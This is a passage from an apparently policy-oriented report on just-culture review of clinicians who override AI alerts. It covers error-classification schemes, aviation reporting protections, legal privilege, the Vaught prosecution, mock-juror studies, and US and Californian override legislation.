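4. Would a comparable person have done the same? If not, were there faults in training, selection or experience? If there were none, the error may be negligent.
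5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need training or counselling, even if this error was blameless.

For the fourth question, the *substitution test*, the reviewer asks whether someone with similar qualifications and experience would probably have acted differently in the same circumstances. If not, blaming the individual will not prevent the next error.

Reviewers are poor at imagining what other people would do, so it's better to put the facts to several colleagues without revealing the outcome. Suppose 40 per cent of comparable nurses would override a certain alert. If a manager asks one nurse, there is a 60 per cent chance she will say she would have followed it. If the manager asks five, the chance that all of them say so is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent.

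The test has a more serious weakness when the issue is independent judgment. If a nurse overrides a machine after noticing an error that most of her colleagues would miss, she fails the test, because they would have followed the machine. If fear of the log then makes her colleagues more compliant, the test becomes even harder to pass. A nurse who follows bad advice passes if most of her colleagues would have followed it too. For overrides, reviewers should instead ask whether a competent colleague who knew the same facts would consider the decision reasonable, even if that colleague would have decided differently.

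Marx's later scheme has three categories, each with its own response:

| Conduct | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A slip, lapse or mistake that the person did not choose to make | Console |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose risk the person does not recognise or wrongly thinks justified | Coach |
| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sanction |

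The technologist who forgot the patient's own blood made a human error. The phlebotomist who labelled her tubes at the nurses' station probably engaged in at-risk behaviour, since she chose to leave the bedside but seems to have thought it harmless. A technologist who knew that two samples might be mixed up and released the blood anyway to finish her shift on time would be reckless. The category does not depend on how severe the harm was, so reviewers who apply the definitions strictly have some protection against outcome bias.

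NHS England's just culture guide adapts this kind of questioning for health service managers. A manager has to take each act through the questions separately, asking first whether the person meant to cause harm and then whether illness or substance abuse played a part. In the *foresight test*, the manager asks whether an agreed protocol or accepted practice applied, whether it was workable and in routine use, and whether the person knowingly departed from it. If the answer to any of these is no, the guide advises against singling the person out. If all are yes, the manager applies the substitution test, which also covers missed training and poor supervision, and then considers mitigating circumstances.

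### Whether reviewers agree

These tools can make a decision look more objective than it is, because two reviewers may answer the same question differently. Under the ASAP rules in force before 2020, committees had to exclude violations involving "intentional disregard for safety". The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had given two examples of such disregard but had not defined it, and that several committee members surveyed between 2005 and 2007 had trouble interpreting the phrase.

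The audit began with a disagreement of this kind. In January 2006, in El Paso, Texas, a contract mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident within 24 hours, and the ASAP committee accepted their report because it found no intentional disregard for safety. Another FAA inspector strongly believed there had been, and complained. Accident investigators later found that poor training of contract mechanics had contributed, as had the airport's failure to publicise its ban on running engines above idle near the terminal.

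The inspectors may have differed because the rule was vague, because the FAA's committee member had once flown for the same airline, or because everyone knew that a man had died. The FAA's current rules define reckless and intentional conduct, which may reduce disagreement about what those terms mean, but the rules cannot establish what a person knew at the time or whether a committee member is loyal to a former employer.

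The surveys and the El Paso case show that reviewers can disagree, but not how often. To measure this, a hospital can have two reviewers classify the same cases separately before discussing them, but it should compare their agreement rate with the rate expected by chance. If each reviewer labels 80 per cent of cases human error and gives the rest one other label, they will agree on about 68 per cent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²) even if they assign the labels at random. An agreement rate of 70 per cent would therefore be barely better than chance.

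### Who draws the line

Tony Licu, the head of a safety unit at EUROCONTROL, complained in 2023 that people overcomplicate just culture by inventing flow diagrams and substitution tests. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, raised a more fundamental objection in *Just Culture* (2007). He argued that people with authority draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct after the event, rather than finding it as a fact, so an organisation should worry more about who draws the line than about where it falls.

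When a hospital reviews a nurse's logged override of an AI tool, the manager who bought the tool may find it easier to conclude that the nurse was careless than that the tool gives too many false alarms. The nurse's colleagues may lean the other way, because they could be judged next. Both could use the same decision tree and reach opposite answers because they disagree about whether a procedure was "workable".

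Dekker's alternative is a *restorative* just culture. The people affected ask who has been hurt, what they need, and who has an obligation to meet those needs, rather than which rule someone broke and what penalty fits. If a nurse overrides an alert and a patient is harmed, the family may need an explanation and an apology, the nurse may need support, and the hospital may owe its staff a better alert. The nurse is still accountable, because she has to give an honest account and help put things right.

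This approach avoids many arguments about categories, but it cannot avoid every decision about blame. If a nurse was drunk or falsified the patient's record, someone has to decide whether she can work the next day, even if the family forgives her. Reason's case against a blanket amnesty applies here too. EUROCONTROL's manifesto combines the two views by making support for the people involved the first priority after an accident, while keeping the exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which it describes as very rare.

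Even if some line is unavoidable, Dekker's question of who draws it is still useful, because an organisation can decide that in advance. One answer is the three-party ASAP committee, in which neither the airline nor the union can normally exclude a report alone. A hospital could form a committee of a clinician chosen by staff, a manager from another department and an outside member, and invite the patient or family to the restorative part of the process.

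### A nurse overrides a sepsis alert

Suppose a patient returns to the ward after a hip operation. At 10 p.m. a computer warns of possible sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and recommends blood tests and a call to the doctor. The nurse closes the alert and does neither. By 4 a.m. the patient is in intensive care with sepsis.

She tells the gatekeeper that the patient was in pain, which can also raise the heart rate. She gave him a painkiller, and his heart rate fell from 118 to 96 beats per minute. She planned to check him again at 11 p.m., but an emergency at the next bed kept her away until 12:30 a.m. The care record confirms the painkiller, the heart rates and the time of the second check. Reviewers should consider the override and the late check separately.

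Before they apply any tool to the override, they need to ask whether the hospital required her to follow the alert. Under one possible policy, a nurse must assess the patient and may close the alert if she finds a better explanation. Under another, she must call a doctor after every alert, whatever she thinks. The classification tools give different answers under the two policies:

| Tool | She may close the alert | She must call a doctor |
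|---|---|---|
| Reason's tree | No violation; if colleagues would have done the same, a blameless error | A knowing violation; reviewers ask whether the rule was workable and correct |
| Marx's categories | No good fit, because the hospital asked her to make this choice | At-risk if she thought closing it was safe, reckless if she knowingly disregarded a serious danger |
| NHS England's guide | No departure from protocol, so no case for singling her out | If the rule was workable and in routine use, on to the substitution test |

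Under the first policy, her override broke no rule, because the hospital had given her the authority to decide. Even "blameless error" may be the wrong description, since a bad outcome can follow a reasonable decision that contained no error. Calling it at-risk behaviour would be worse, because the response would be to coach her, and she would most likely learn to obey the next alert whether or not she believed it. Reviewers should ask only whether her judgment was reasonable given what she knew at 10 p.m. If it was not, she still broke no rule, but she may need training in recognising sepsis.

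Under the second policy, she broke a rule, and the reviewers have to find out whether anyone could follow it. Suppose one doctor covers five wards overnight, each ward has 12 alerts in a 12-hour shift, and each call takes 10 minutes. Answering them all would take 5 × 12 × 10 = 600 minutes, or 10 of the doctor's 12 hours. Nurses would have to break such a rule routinely, and disciplining this one would not change that. If there were only two alerts a night and a doctor were free, the same override would be much harder to defend.

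The second policy also affects her willingness to explain. A committee that copied ASAP's exclusion for intentional conduct would exclude her if she admitted knowingly breaking the rule. She would do better to claim that she had never seen the alert, and the hospital would lose the information about the painkiller. The hospital would need an exception, broader than the one for pilots' emergencies, for staff who broke the rule for a patient-safety reason.

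The late check is simpler to judge. Most nurses would have stayed with the emergency at the next bed, so she passes the substitution test. The hospital might add a reminder that goes to a second nurse when a check is overdue.

The hospital may never have said whether staff must follow an alert, and reviewers may then decide based on how the case turned out. Ethicists disagree about what clinicians should do. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) identifies three approaches: clinicians should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another clinician. A reviewer who favours deference will think the nurse needs an excuse for closing the alert. One who favours a second opinion will fault the nurse only for failing to consult someone, not for disagreeing with the alert.

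Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of the three suits every case. Their hypothetical example is a 75-year-old man with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood-thinning drugs, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor him. Clinical guidelines do not settle which to choose, and the patient has told the doctor he worries about bleeding. Neither recommendation is necessarily wrong. If a reviewer recorded the doctor's choice as a wrong override because the clot later grew, the reviewer would be treating a judgment call as a mistake.

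A hospital can account for such differences by setting a separate rule for each type of advice. It might require a call to the doctor for alerts that are usually right and leave treatment recommendations to the clinician's judgment. It should publish these rules before staff use the tool, and reviewers should apply the version in force at the time of the override.

When a person followed the machine, reviewers also need to ask whether the rules allowed her to rely on it. Suppose the computer scored a patient as low risk, and the nurse skipped a check she would otherwise have made. If the policy required her to assess patients herself, the low score does not excuse the missing check.

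## Keeping review records out of discipline and the courts

If the nurse who closed the sepsis alert gives the gatekeeper an honest account, her employer could use it to dismiss her, the state nursing board to suspend her licence, the patient's lawyer to win damages and a prosecutor to charge her with a crime. A promise from one of them doesn't bind the other three, so an organisation has to work out what would stop each of them from using the account.

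In the United States, part of the answer is a *privilege*, a legal right to withhold material from a court or an agency. The main barriers are:

| Who wants the record | Airline flight data | Hospital review material |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | An agreement with the pilots' union | Hospital policy, and a federal ban on punishing people for reporting |
| Regulator | A federal rule, except for criminal or deliberate acts | A federal privilege |
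| Civil court | No settled protection | The same privilege, which leaves out the patient's chart |
| Prosecutor | No protection for criminal acts | The same privilege, with a narrow exception for criminal cases |

### The FAA's promise about flight data

US airlines and pilots' associations supported voluntary flight-data programmes in the 1990s but said they would not continue without legal protection. In 2000, Congress told the FAA to propose a rule. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) contains the resulting rule, section 13.401 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for "criminal or deliberate acts".

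The FAA's draft had barred the use of the data only in punitive enforcement, leaving the agency free to use it in remedial action. Airlines and unions objected that this would destroy the programmes, and the FAA dropped the distinction between the two.

To qualify, an airline must follow an FAA-approved plan for collecting and analysing the data and correcting the problems it finds. It must also send the FAA summary statistics and report each correction. If the FAA later withdraws its approval, only data collected after the withdrawal lose protection.

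The rule does not protect a pilot from evidence that the FAA obtains elsewhere. If the summary statistics show fast descents at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and act on what they see. The agency said in 2001 that it expected to use the statistics this way.

The exception for deliberate acts is a bigger problem for overrides. The captain who saw the ridge and continued her approach acted deliberately. The 2001 rule defines flight data but not "deliberate", so the exception might cover only deliberate breaches of a regulation, or any considered decision that turned out to break one. On the second reading, the rule protects slips but leaves many overrides unprotected. A rule written for override logs should say that choosing to depart from a machine's advice does not by itself count as a deliberate act under the exception.

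Section 13.401 binds only the FAA. A manager who used flight data to suspend a pilot would not violate it, although the FAA might withdraw its approval of the airline's flight-data program if the airline had not followed its plan. The pilot's protection from her employer comes from the letter her union signed.

### Disclosure to the public and the courts

Airlines also worried that if they gave data to a government agency, anyone could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Some refused to let the FAA take flight data off their premises. Congress responded with a law in 1996, which the FAA put into effect through Part 193 of its regulations. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) explains the rule. The FAA must withhold voluntarily submitted safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that the information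 helps the agency do its work, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties.

Some commenters on the proposal objected that the public needs to see how the government responds to safety problems. One called it paternalistic to withhold information because people might misuse it. The FAA agreed that possible misuse was not a sufficient reason for secrecy, but argued that airlines would otherwise keep the data to themselves. Other commenters wanted the FAA to make reporting compulsory. The FAA answered that companies required to report tend to report only what the rule requires.

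This argument applies only partly to an override log. The computer records each override whether or not anyone cooperates, but people may not explain their overrides unless the records are kept secret.

Part 193 stops federal agencies from disclosing what they receive, but its definition of an agency excludes the courts and Congress. It also doesn't cover the originals held by the airline, which a passenger's lawyer can request after a crash. US trial judges have disagreed about similar requests for ASAP reports. After the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege, which the other side can overcome by showing enough need. A federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise one after the 2006 Comair crash at Lexington.

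Deleting identities early helps only until a lawsuit becomes likely. A company then generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so a crew whose flight ended badly may lose the protection that other crews get from routine deletion.

### European prosecutors

Regulation 376/2014 restrains European employers, but national criminal law takes precedence over it. Subject to that law, governments must not start proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they learn of only because someone reported them under the regulation. An override is hard to describe as inadvertent. A prosecutor who hears of an override from a passenger has not learned of it only through a report, and an automatic log entry may not count as a report.

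The regulation also requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will balance the administration of justice against the continued supply of safety information. Such an agreement can settle, before a fatal accident happens, who decides whether a prosecutor sees a review file, but it cannot guarantee that no prosecutor will ever see a pilot's file.

### What a US hospital can keep privileged

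The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals stronger protection in civil courts than airlines have. It covers reports and analyses that staff write in order to send to the hospital's *patient safety organisation*, a federally listed outside body that collects and analyses safety information. Once sent, such a document becomes *patient safety work product*. Lawyers cannot obtain it by subpoena or put it in evidence, and a licensing board cannot use it against a clinician.

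A prosecutor can obtain it only if a judge inspects it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, that the evidence matters to the case and that it is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids a hospital to punish someone for reporting in good faith, but that clause does not forbid the hospital to discipline a nurse for the override she reported.

The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records, and sending a copy to a patient safety organisation does not make the original privileged. In Dr Lowe's case, the gatekeeper's notes of their conversation could be privileged, but his report on the scan and the AI system's stored output probably could not. A lawyer could also question him under oath about what he saw that night, because the privilege protects what he told the reviewers, not the facts.

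The supreme courts of Kentucky, in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), and Florida, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), also refused to extend the privilege to incident records that state law requires hospitals to create, even when a hospital keeps them in its patient-safety system. If governments start to require override logs, or monitoring reports based on them, the same reasoning could let patients' lawyers obtain those records.

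The closest existing thing to an override log is the *audit trail*, the electronic record of who opened or changed a patient's chart and when. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeal court ordered a hospital to produce the audit trail from just after a patient's surgery, because it could show what care he had received. An AI log would often reveal more, since it could show that the doctor had dismissed a machine's warning.

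Staff should therefore assume that a lawyer may read any override reason they type, and they may type as little as possible as a result. This is another argument for asking only for a short reason at the time and leaving the fuller account to a conversation that the hospital has arranged to be privileged.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old with a brain bleed who was anxious about a scan. The doctor had ordered Versed. Vaught typed "VE" into the dispensing cabinet but did not find the drug, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override function, which gave her access to more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

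Prosecutors said that Vaught missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. Vecuronium also comes as a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, whereas Versed is already a liquid. Vaught gave the injection and left. Murphey was later found unresponsive and died the next day.

All four users of a record then became involved. Vaught admitted the mistake at once, and the hospital dismissed her within weeks. The hospital settled with the family out of court but did not report the error to regulators as it should have. Regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip in 2018. Tennessee's health department at first decided to take no action against her licence. After prosecutors charged her in February 2019, the department reopened the case, and the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent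 homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Prosecutors had treated the override itself as reckless. Vaught replied that nurses used overrides every day and that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 in three days, according to Kelman's (2022) Kaiser Health News report, *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry*. If she was right, the override easily passes the substitution test. Taking the wrong drug and missing the warnings are separate acts that a reviewer would have to judge separately.

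Nor was the override a disagreement with advice, since Vaught believed she was fetching the drug the doctor had ordered.

The verdict also shows that a criminal court can punish conduct that a hospital's policy would not. In Tennessee, someone is reckless if they consciously disregard a serious risk. They are criminally negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed, and the failure is a gross departure from ordinary care. The jury rejected the charge of recklessness but found her criminally negligent. Marx would reserve punishment for recklessness and console or coach someone who did not recognise a risk. A hospital can use Marx's categories in its own discipline, but it cannot promise that prosecutors will follow them.

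The federal privilege was little help to her because prosecutors could make their case without the hospital's confidential analysis. They could use ordinary hospital records and an interview in which she had described her mistakes to state investigators.

The American Nurses Association and its Tennessee branch warned that the verdict set a dangerous precedent and would discourage nurses from reporting errors. That prediction is hard to test because concealed errors do not appear in the count of reports. In 2024, Kentucky passed House Bill 159, which gives health care providers immunity from criminal liability for harm caused in the course of care, except in cases of gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. A Kentucky prosecutor facing the same facts could still argue that the nurse had been grossly negligent.

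### How mock jurors judge departures from AI advice

Criminal charges over medical errors are rare. Clinicians have more reason to fear malpractice claims, in which jurors decide whether the care was reasonable. Two experiments tested whether jurors judge a clinician differently when an AI system had given advice.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor choosing a drug dose for a cancer patient. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

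Doctors who accepted the AI's recommendation of the standard dose were judged more favorably than those who rejected it and so went against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care saw no comparable benefit, so they got less credit for following normal practice than one might expect.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The story varied what the AI had found. The shares who sided with the patient were:

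| What the AI found | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI detected it | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning fared much worse than one whose AI had also missed the abnormality, by 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. Having an AI that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection compared with having no AI, since the difference was at most 6 points and could easily be due to chance with roughly 130 people in each group.

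These results fit McLaughlin and Spiess's expectation that people will be most reluctant to override warnings. The law can therefore make staff more reluctant to override alarms, even in a hospital that never disciplines anyone.

Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed case, those who learned how often it raised false alarms were less inclined to blame the radiologist for dismissing its warning. A hospital can calculate that figure if it reviews agreements as well as overrides. The log that a patient's lawyer uses to prove a warning appeared can then also help the radiologist explain why dismissing it was reasonable.

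Participants in both experiments read short written stories and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They also cover only cases in which a patient was harmed and leave out overrides that saved someone, which never reach a jury.

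### The Right to Override Act

Senator Markey's *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) is the most direct attempt to protect clinicians who disagree with AI. He introduced the bill on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee the same day. It will not take effect unless Congress passes it.

The bill's definition of *override data* covers any data about following or departing from an AI system's output, including metadata and audit data. If the bill protected only records of disagreement, a manager could obtain the records of agreement and identify the disagreements by elimination.

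Employers would have to adopt a policy that lets professionals promptly override an output when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Requiring that overrides be prompt might help the nurses who, according to Markey, had to find a supervisor on another floor. The policy would also have to prohibit sharing override data about a named professional, or about a group small enough for others to infer who its members are. Under this rule, the Sunday-night figures for Shah and Lowe could not be shared.

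However, the bill has no exception for safety review. It allows a hospital to review the AI's performance, but does not specify whether a gatekeeper may receive a named entry in order to ring the person concerned. "Sharing" might mean either passing the data outside a small authorised team or giving them to anyone at all. On the second, stricter reading, the hospital could not ask Lowe about his overrides, though it could still count them.

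The ban would restrict lawyers less than reviewers, because it does not apply in a civil, criminal or administrative action involving malpractice, negligence or the violation of any law. A patient's lawyer could therefore use named override data, as could a prosecutor or, in a suitable case, a licensing board. The 2005 patient-safety law does nearly the opposite, letting a hospital study its review material while keeping most of it out of court. A better clause would let a gatekeeper receive named data for learning and would make the resulting account privileged.

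The ban on reprisals would bar an employer from taking adverse action against a professional for an override that complied with the policy. Adverse action includes a poor evaluation, a worse schedule or a retaliatory investigation. A worker could sue, with statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each such violation, and the Labor Department could impose penalties of up to $76,987, or ten times that for repeat violations.

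No equivalent clause protects a professional who follows the AI in good faith and turns out to be wrong. A hospital could discipline her for relying on a tool it told her to use, so the bill could make professionals too quick to override the AI.

For complaints to the Labor Department, the U.S. Senate bill uses the burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The worker has to show that a protected act, such as an override, contributed to the employer's decision, but not that it was the only reason. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

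Under a final clause, the bill does not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. This preserves the rights of injured patients but leaves in place the pressure that Bernstein and colleagues measured.

### California's vetoed bill

California came closer to passing such a law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association and the state's Labor Federation. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill barred employers from retaliating against workers both for overriding a system and for complying with one that the employer had approved.

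The bill also dealt with companies that try to shift blame to clinicians. A *superseding cause* is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Suppose an AI tool fails to flag internal bleeding, a nurse relies on it and the patient dies. The developer might argue that it owes nothing because the nurse's failure to override the tool was the true cause. The bill barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. The developer could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault, and a jury could have put her share at, say, 30 per cent.

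Groups representing physicians, hospitals, health plans and life-science companies opposed the bill. They argued that it would burden tools that had worked for years, such as basic medication alerts and clinical scoring systems, and would take time away from patients. TechNet, a technology industry group, and two allied organisations said the wording could cover note-taking and scheduling software. They also objected to a ban on technology that would "replace or limit" professional judgment. They said that AI that screens scans for tumours already replaces some of a radiologist's judgment, and that radiologists have welcomed it.

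After strong objections to the bill's scope, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that met several of them. The amended bill covered only systems whose outputs inform clinical decisions. It dropped the ban on replacing judgment and a declaration that workers should not suffer for relying in good faith on approved technology. It also limited the ban on retaliation to action "based solely on" an override or on reliance. The version of 23 April still contained that wording (California Legislature, 2026).

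The word "solely" means a worker could rarely prove her case, because an employer can nearly always find a second reason to dismiss her. Suppose a hospital dismisses the sepsis nurse and gives two reasons, the closed alert and the late check. Even if it would have overlooked the late check on any other night, the override was not its only reason.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he thought the "solely based on" standard was impractical and said that the labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The phrase "solely based on" had entered the bill as a concession to its opponents. Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

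Replacing "solely" with the federal bill's whistleblower standard could solve the first problem, because courts and agencies already know that test. The second problem is harder to avoid, because the commissioner cannot decide whether an employer punished a reasonable override unless someone judges whether the override was reasonable. A panel of clinicians could advise on that question and leave the commissioner to decide why the employer acted. The federal bill, which sends complaints to the Labor Department, has the same problem.

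### The laws California did pass

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the day of the veto. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the law as empowering doctors to make the final call. From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and physicians must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment whenever an AI system informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to do work reserved for licensed staff. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, which the medical board and other professional boards can punish.

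Holland & Knight mention no protection against retaliation in their summary of AB 1979. A hospital must let its nurses disagree with the AI, but the law seems to give a nurse no claim of her own if she loses her job after doing so. It could even add to the pressure on physicians, who might now face a complaint to the medical board if they accept AI advice without thinking.

In early September, KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported on a bill with the same provisions. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it, arguing that its definition of AI was too broad and might cover tools already regulated and widely used. The Chinese-language World Journal's later article *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which relays the *Mercury News*, reports that the state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the final law. The medical association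 had opposed earlier versions until the bill's author narrowed the wording. World Journal adds that neither the author's office nor the nurses' union could give an example of a current use that the law would forbid.

In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) reported for the news site CalMatters that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for that year. Both of the vetoed bills would have protected health care workers, but one of the seven, SB 947, may still help them. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based only on software output. A person has to corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review or the employee's work.

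If a dashboard ranked radiologists by override rate, a manager could not dismiss the one at the top on the ranking alone. But the manager could search that radiologist's reports for an override that had gone badly and cite it as the corroborating evidence. To prevent that, California's clinicians will still need a written agreement with their employer about what it may do with the log, like those airline pilots negotiated.

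## Measuring whether the review scheme works

A written agreement limits what an employer may do with an override log, but the employer can't tell from it whether staff believe the promise. A review scheme works if people explain their overrides honestly and keep overriding the machine when they have good reason to. Airlines and hospitals have mostly measured things that are easier to count, such as reports, survey answers and disciplinary cases.

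### Results from airlines

By 2008, 20 US airlines were analysing flight data under FOQA and 61 had ASAP schemes. AeroSafety World wrote that year that these airlines had seen "measurable safety improvements", but gave no figures. It added that airlines had until then lacked a robust way to compare their results with the rest of the industry. Without one, an airline that had fewer fast approaches than before could not tell whether its own programme had caused the drop or whether every airline had improved, perhaps because controllers had changed the arrival routes.

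Airlines and the FAA now pool this information, and the FAA says the contributing operators account for 99 per cent of operations in US airspace. Federal law keeps the results from the public, which persuades airlines to take part but also stops outsiders from checking the benefits. In its 2026 filing, the FAA says that wide use of flight-data programmes could reduce accident rates, but it does not give event rates from before and after airlines adopted them.

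Accidents are too rare to show whether one airline's programme works. The 2006 Comair crash at Lexington, in which the crew took off from the wrong runway, was the first fatal accident of that kind in 20 years. FAA analysts later found 116 earlier wrong-runway events, but an FAA director told AeroSafety World that probably no single airline would have found more than one in its own database. An airline could go decades without such an accident even if its programme didn't work.

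Recorded events and pilots' reports are common enough to count. Serious events fell by 82 per cent at TAM, and named reports trebled at British Airways, but neither result isolates the effect of the non-punitive rule. To do that, a researcher would need to compare airlines with similar recorders and training but different rules on discipline. Such airlines are hard to find because the ICAO standard of 2005 requires monitoring programmes to be non-punitive, so an airline that starts monitoring normally adopts the non-punitive rule at the same time.

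The lapses in ASAP at four US airlines came closer to an experiment, because the promise not to punish pilots who reported disappeared and then returned while the pilots and aircraft stayed much the same. An airline that also recorded flight data could check whether unsafe events became more common during the lapse. Even then, the contract dispute might explain any change.

There is better evidence that pooled flight data can expose a faulty warning. In 2007, the FAA and the airlines began studying unexplained terrain warnings at several mountain airports, after FOQA data showed the warnings came in clusters. Officials worried that crews who heard them too often would no longer respond immediately. By matching the flight data with radar tracks, analysts found that controllers were giving some crews sharp turns and steep descents, and that the controllers' minimum altitudes did not always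 fit the warning system's logic. The analysts proposed changes to the software, the altitudes and the arrival routes.

The recorders would have captured those warnings under any disciplinary policy. The non-punitive rule contributed indirectly, because the airlines had agreed to share their data only for safety purposes.

### What US hospital staff say

US hospitals share a measure of safety culture, a staff questionnaire run by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal agency. The latest results, in Tyler, Yalden and Fan's *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (2024), cover 445 hospitals. *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders, reports that 284,036 people took part and that the average response rate was 52 per cent. The score for how hospitals respond to error was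 64 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent for teamwork. HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026) invited hospitals to submit newer data, but AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* still listed the 2024 report as current in June 2026.

The score averages the answers to four questions. AHRQ's *2021 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report* (2021), in which the overall score was also 64 per cent, gives the results for each:

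| Statement about the respondent's unit | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
| It focuses on learning from errors more than on blaming people | 71% agreed |
| It fails to support staff involved in errors | 65% disagreed |
| Staff feel that it holds their mistakes against them | 62% disagreed |
| A report feels like a complaint about the person, not the problem | 58% disagreed |

Staff were most positive about the general principle and least positive about what happens to someone named in a report. AHRQ counts "neither agree nor disagree" as unfavourable, so not all of the 42 per cent who gave unfavourable answers to that last question felt that reports targeted people.

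Hospital scores also vary widely around the average, from 34 to 91 per cent. Hospitals volunteer their data, so the sample does not represent the country, and the 2021 and 2024 reports may cover different hospitals. The average could stay the same while some hospitals improve and others decline.

In the 2021 survey, 83 per cent of respondents said that staff usually or always report a mistake that reaches a patient and could have done harm but did not. Only 65 per cent said the same of a mistake that someone catches before it reaches the patient. A justified override often catches a machine's mistake in this way. Hospitals that rely on voluntary reports will therefore hear less about justified overrides than about the machine errors that staff let through, which is an argument for recording both automatically.

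### Hospitals that adopted just culture

Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, tested whether hospitals that said they had adopted just culture did better than those that had not. He surveyed 457 US hospitals about how doctors review one another's cases, and compared the answers with federal quality ratings and AHRQ's survey. Of the 270 hospitals that replied, 211 said they had adopted just culture.

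More than half of the hospitals believed that adopting just culture had helped, but Edwards found no more correlation between adoption and public measures of safety than chance would produce. According to Physician's Weekly (2018), only 45 per cent of staff nationally said that their hospital responded to error without punishment, a modest rise since 2007. AHRQ has since rewritten the questionnaire, so the later score of 64 per cent does not mean that hospitals improved by 19 points. Self-reporting was among the three main sources of cases for review in only 25 hospitals (9 per cent), and adopting just culture made no difference to that.

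Edwards concluded that hospital leaders should be cautious about the model. His results justify caution about the label more than about the practice, because he did not measure what hospitals did after adopting it. Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (2018) points out that a chief executive can endorse just culture and still fire people for errors the system caused. According to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*, some hospitals ran just culture as a separate programme, while others treated it as a set of principles for nurses. In one hospital, union leaders expected it to lead to more dismissals.

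The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 59 hospitals had not adopted just culture, and a hospital may have adopted it because its safety record was poor, which would hide any benefit. The 33 hospitals whose survey respondents rated the effect of just culture as strongly positive also had somewhat better peer review, but the same person may have supplied both ratings.

Edwards also noted that managers rate their hospital's response to error about 20 per cent higher than other staff do. A hospital that asks its managers whether people feel safe explaining an override will probably get an overly favourable answer.

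### The Mersey Care programme

The best-known evidence for restorative just culture comes from Mersey Care, a public provider of mental health and community care around Liverpool with about 8,000 staff. Over 18 months from 2015, it replaced investigations of suspected offenders with conversations among everyone affected by an incident. It also stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, removed judgmental language from its policies and expanded counselling.

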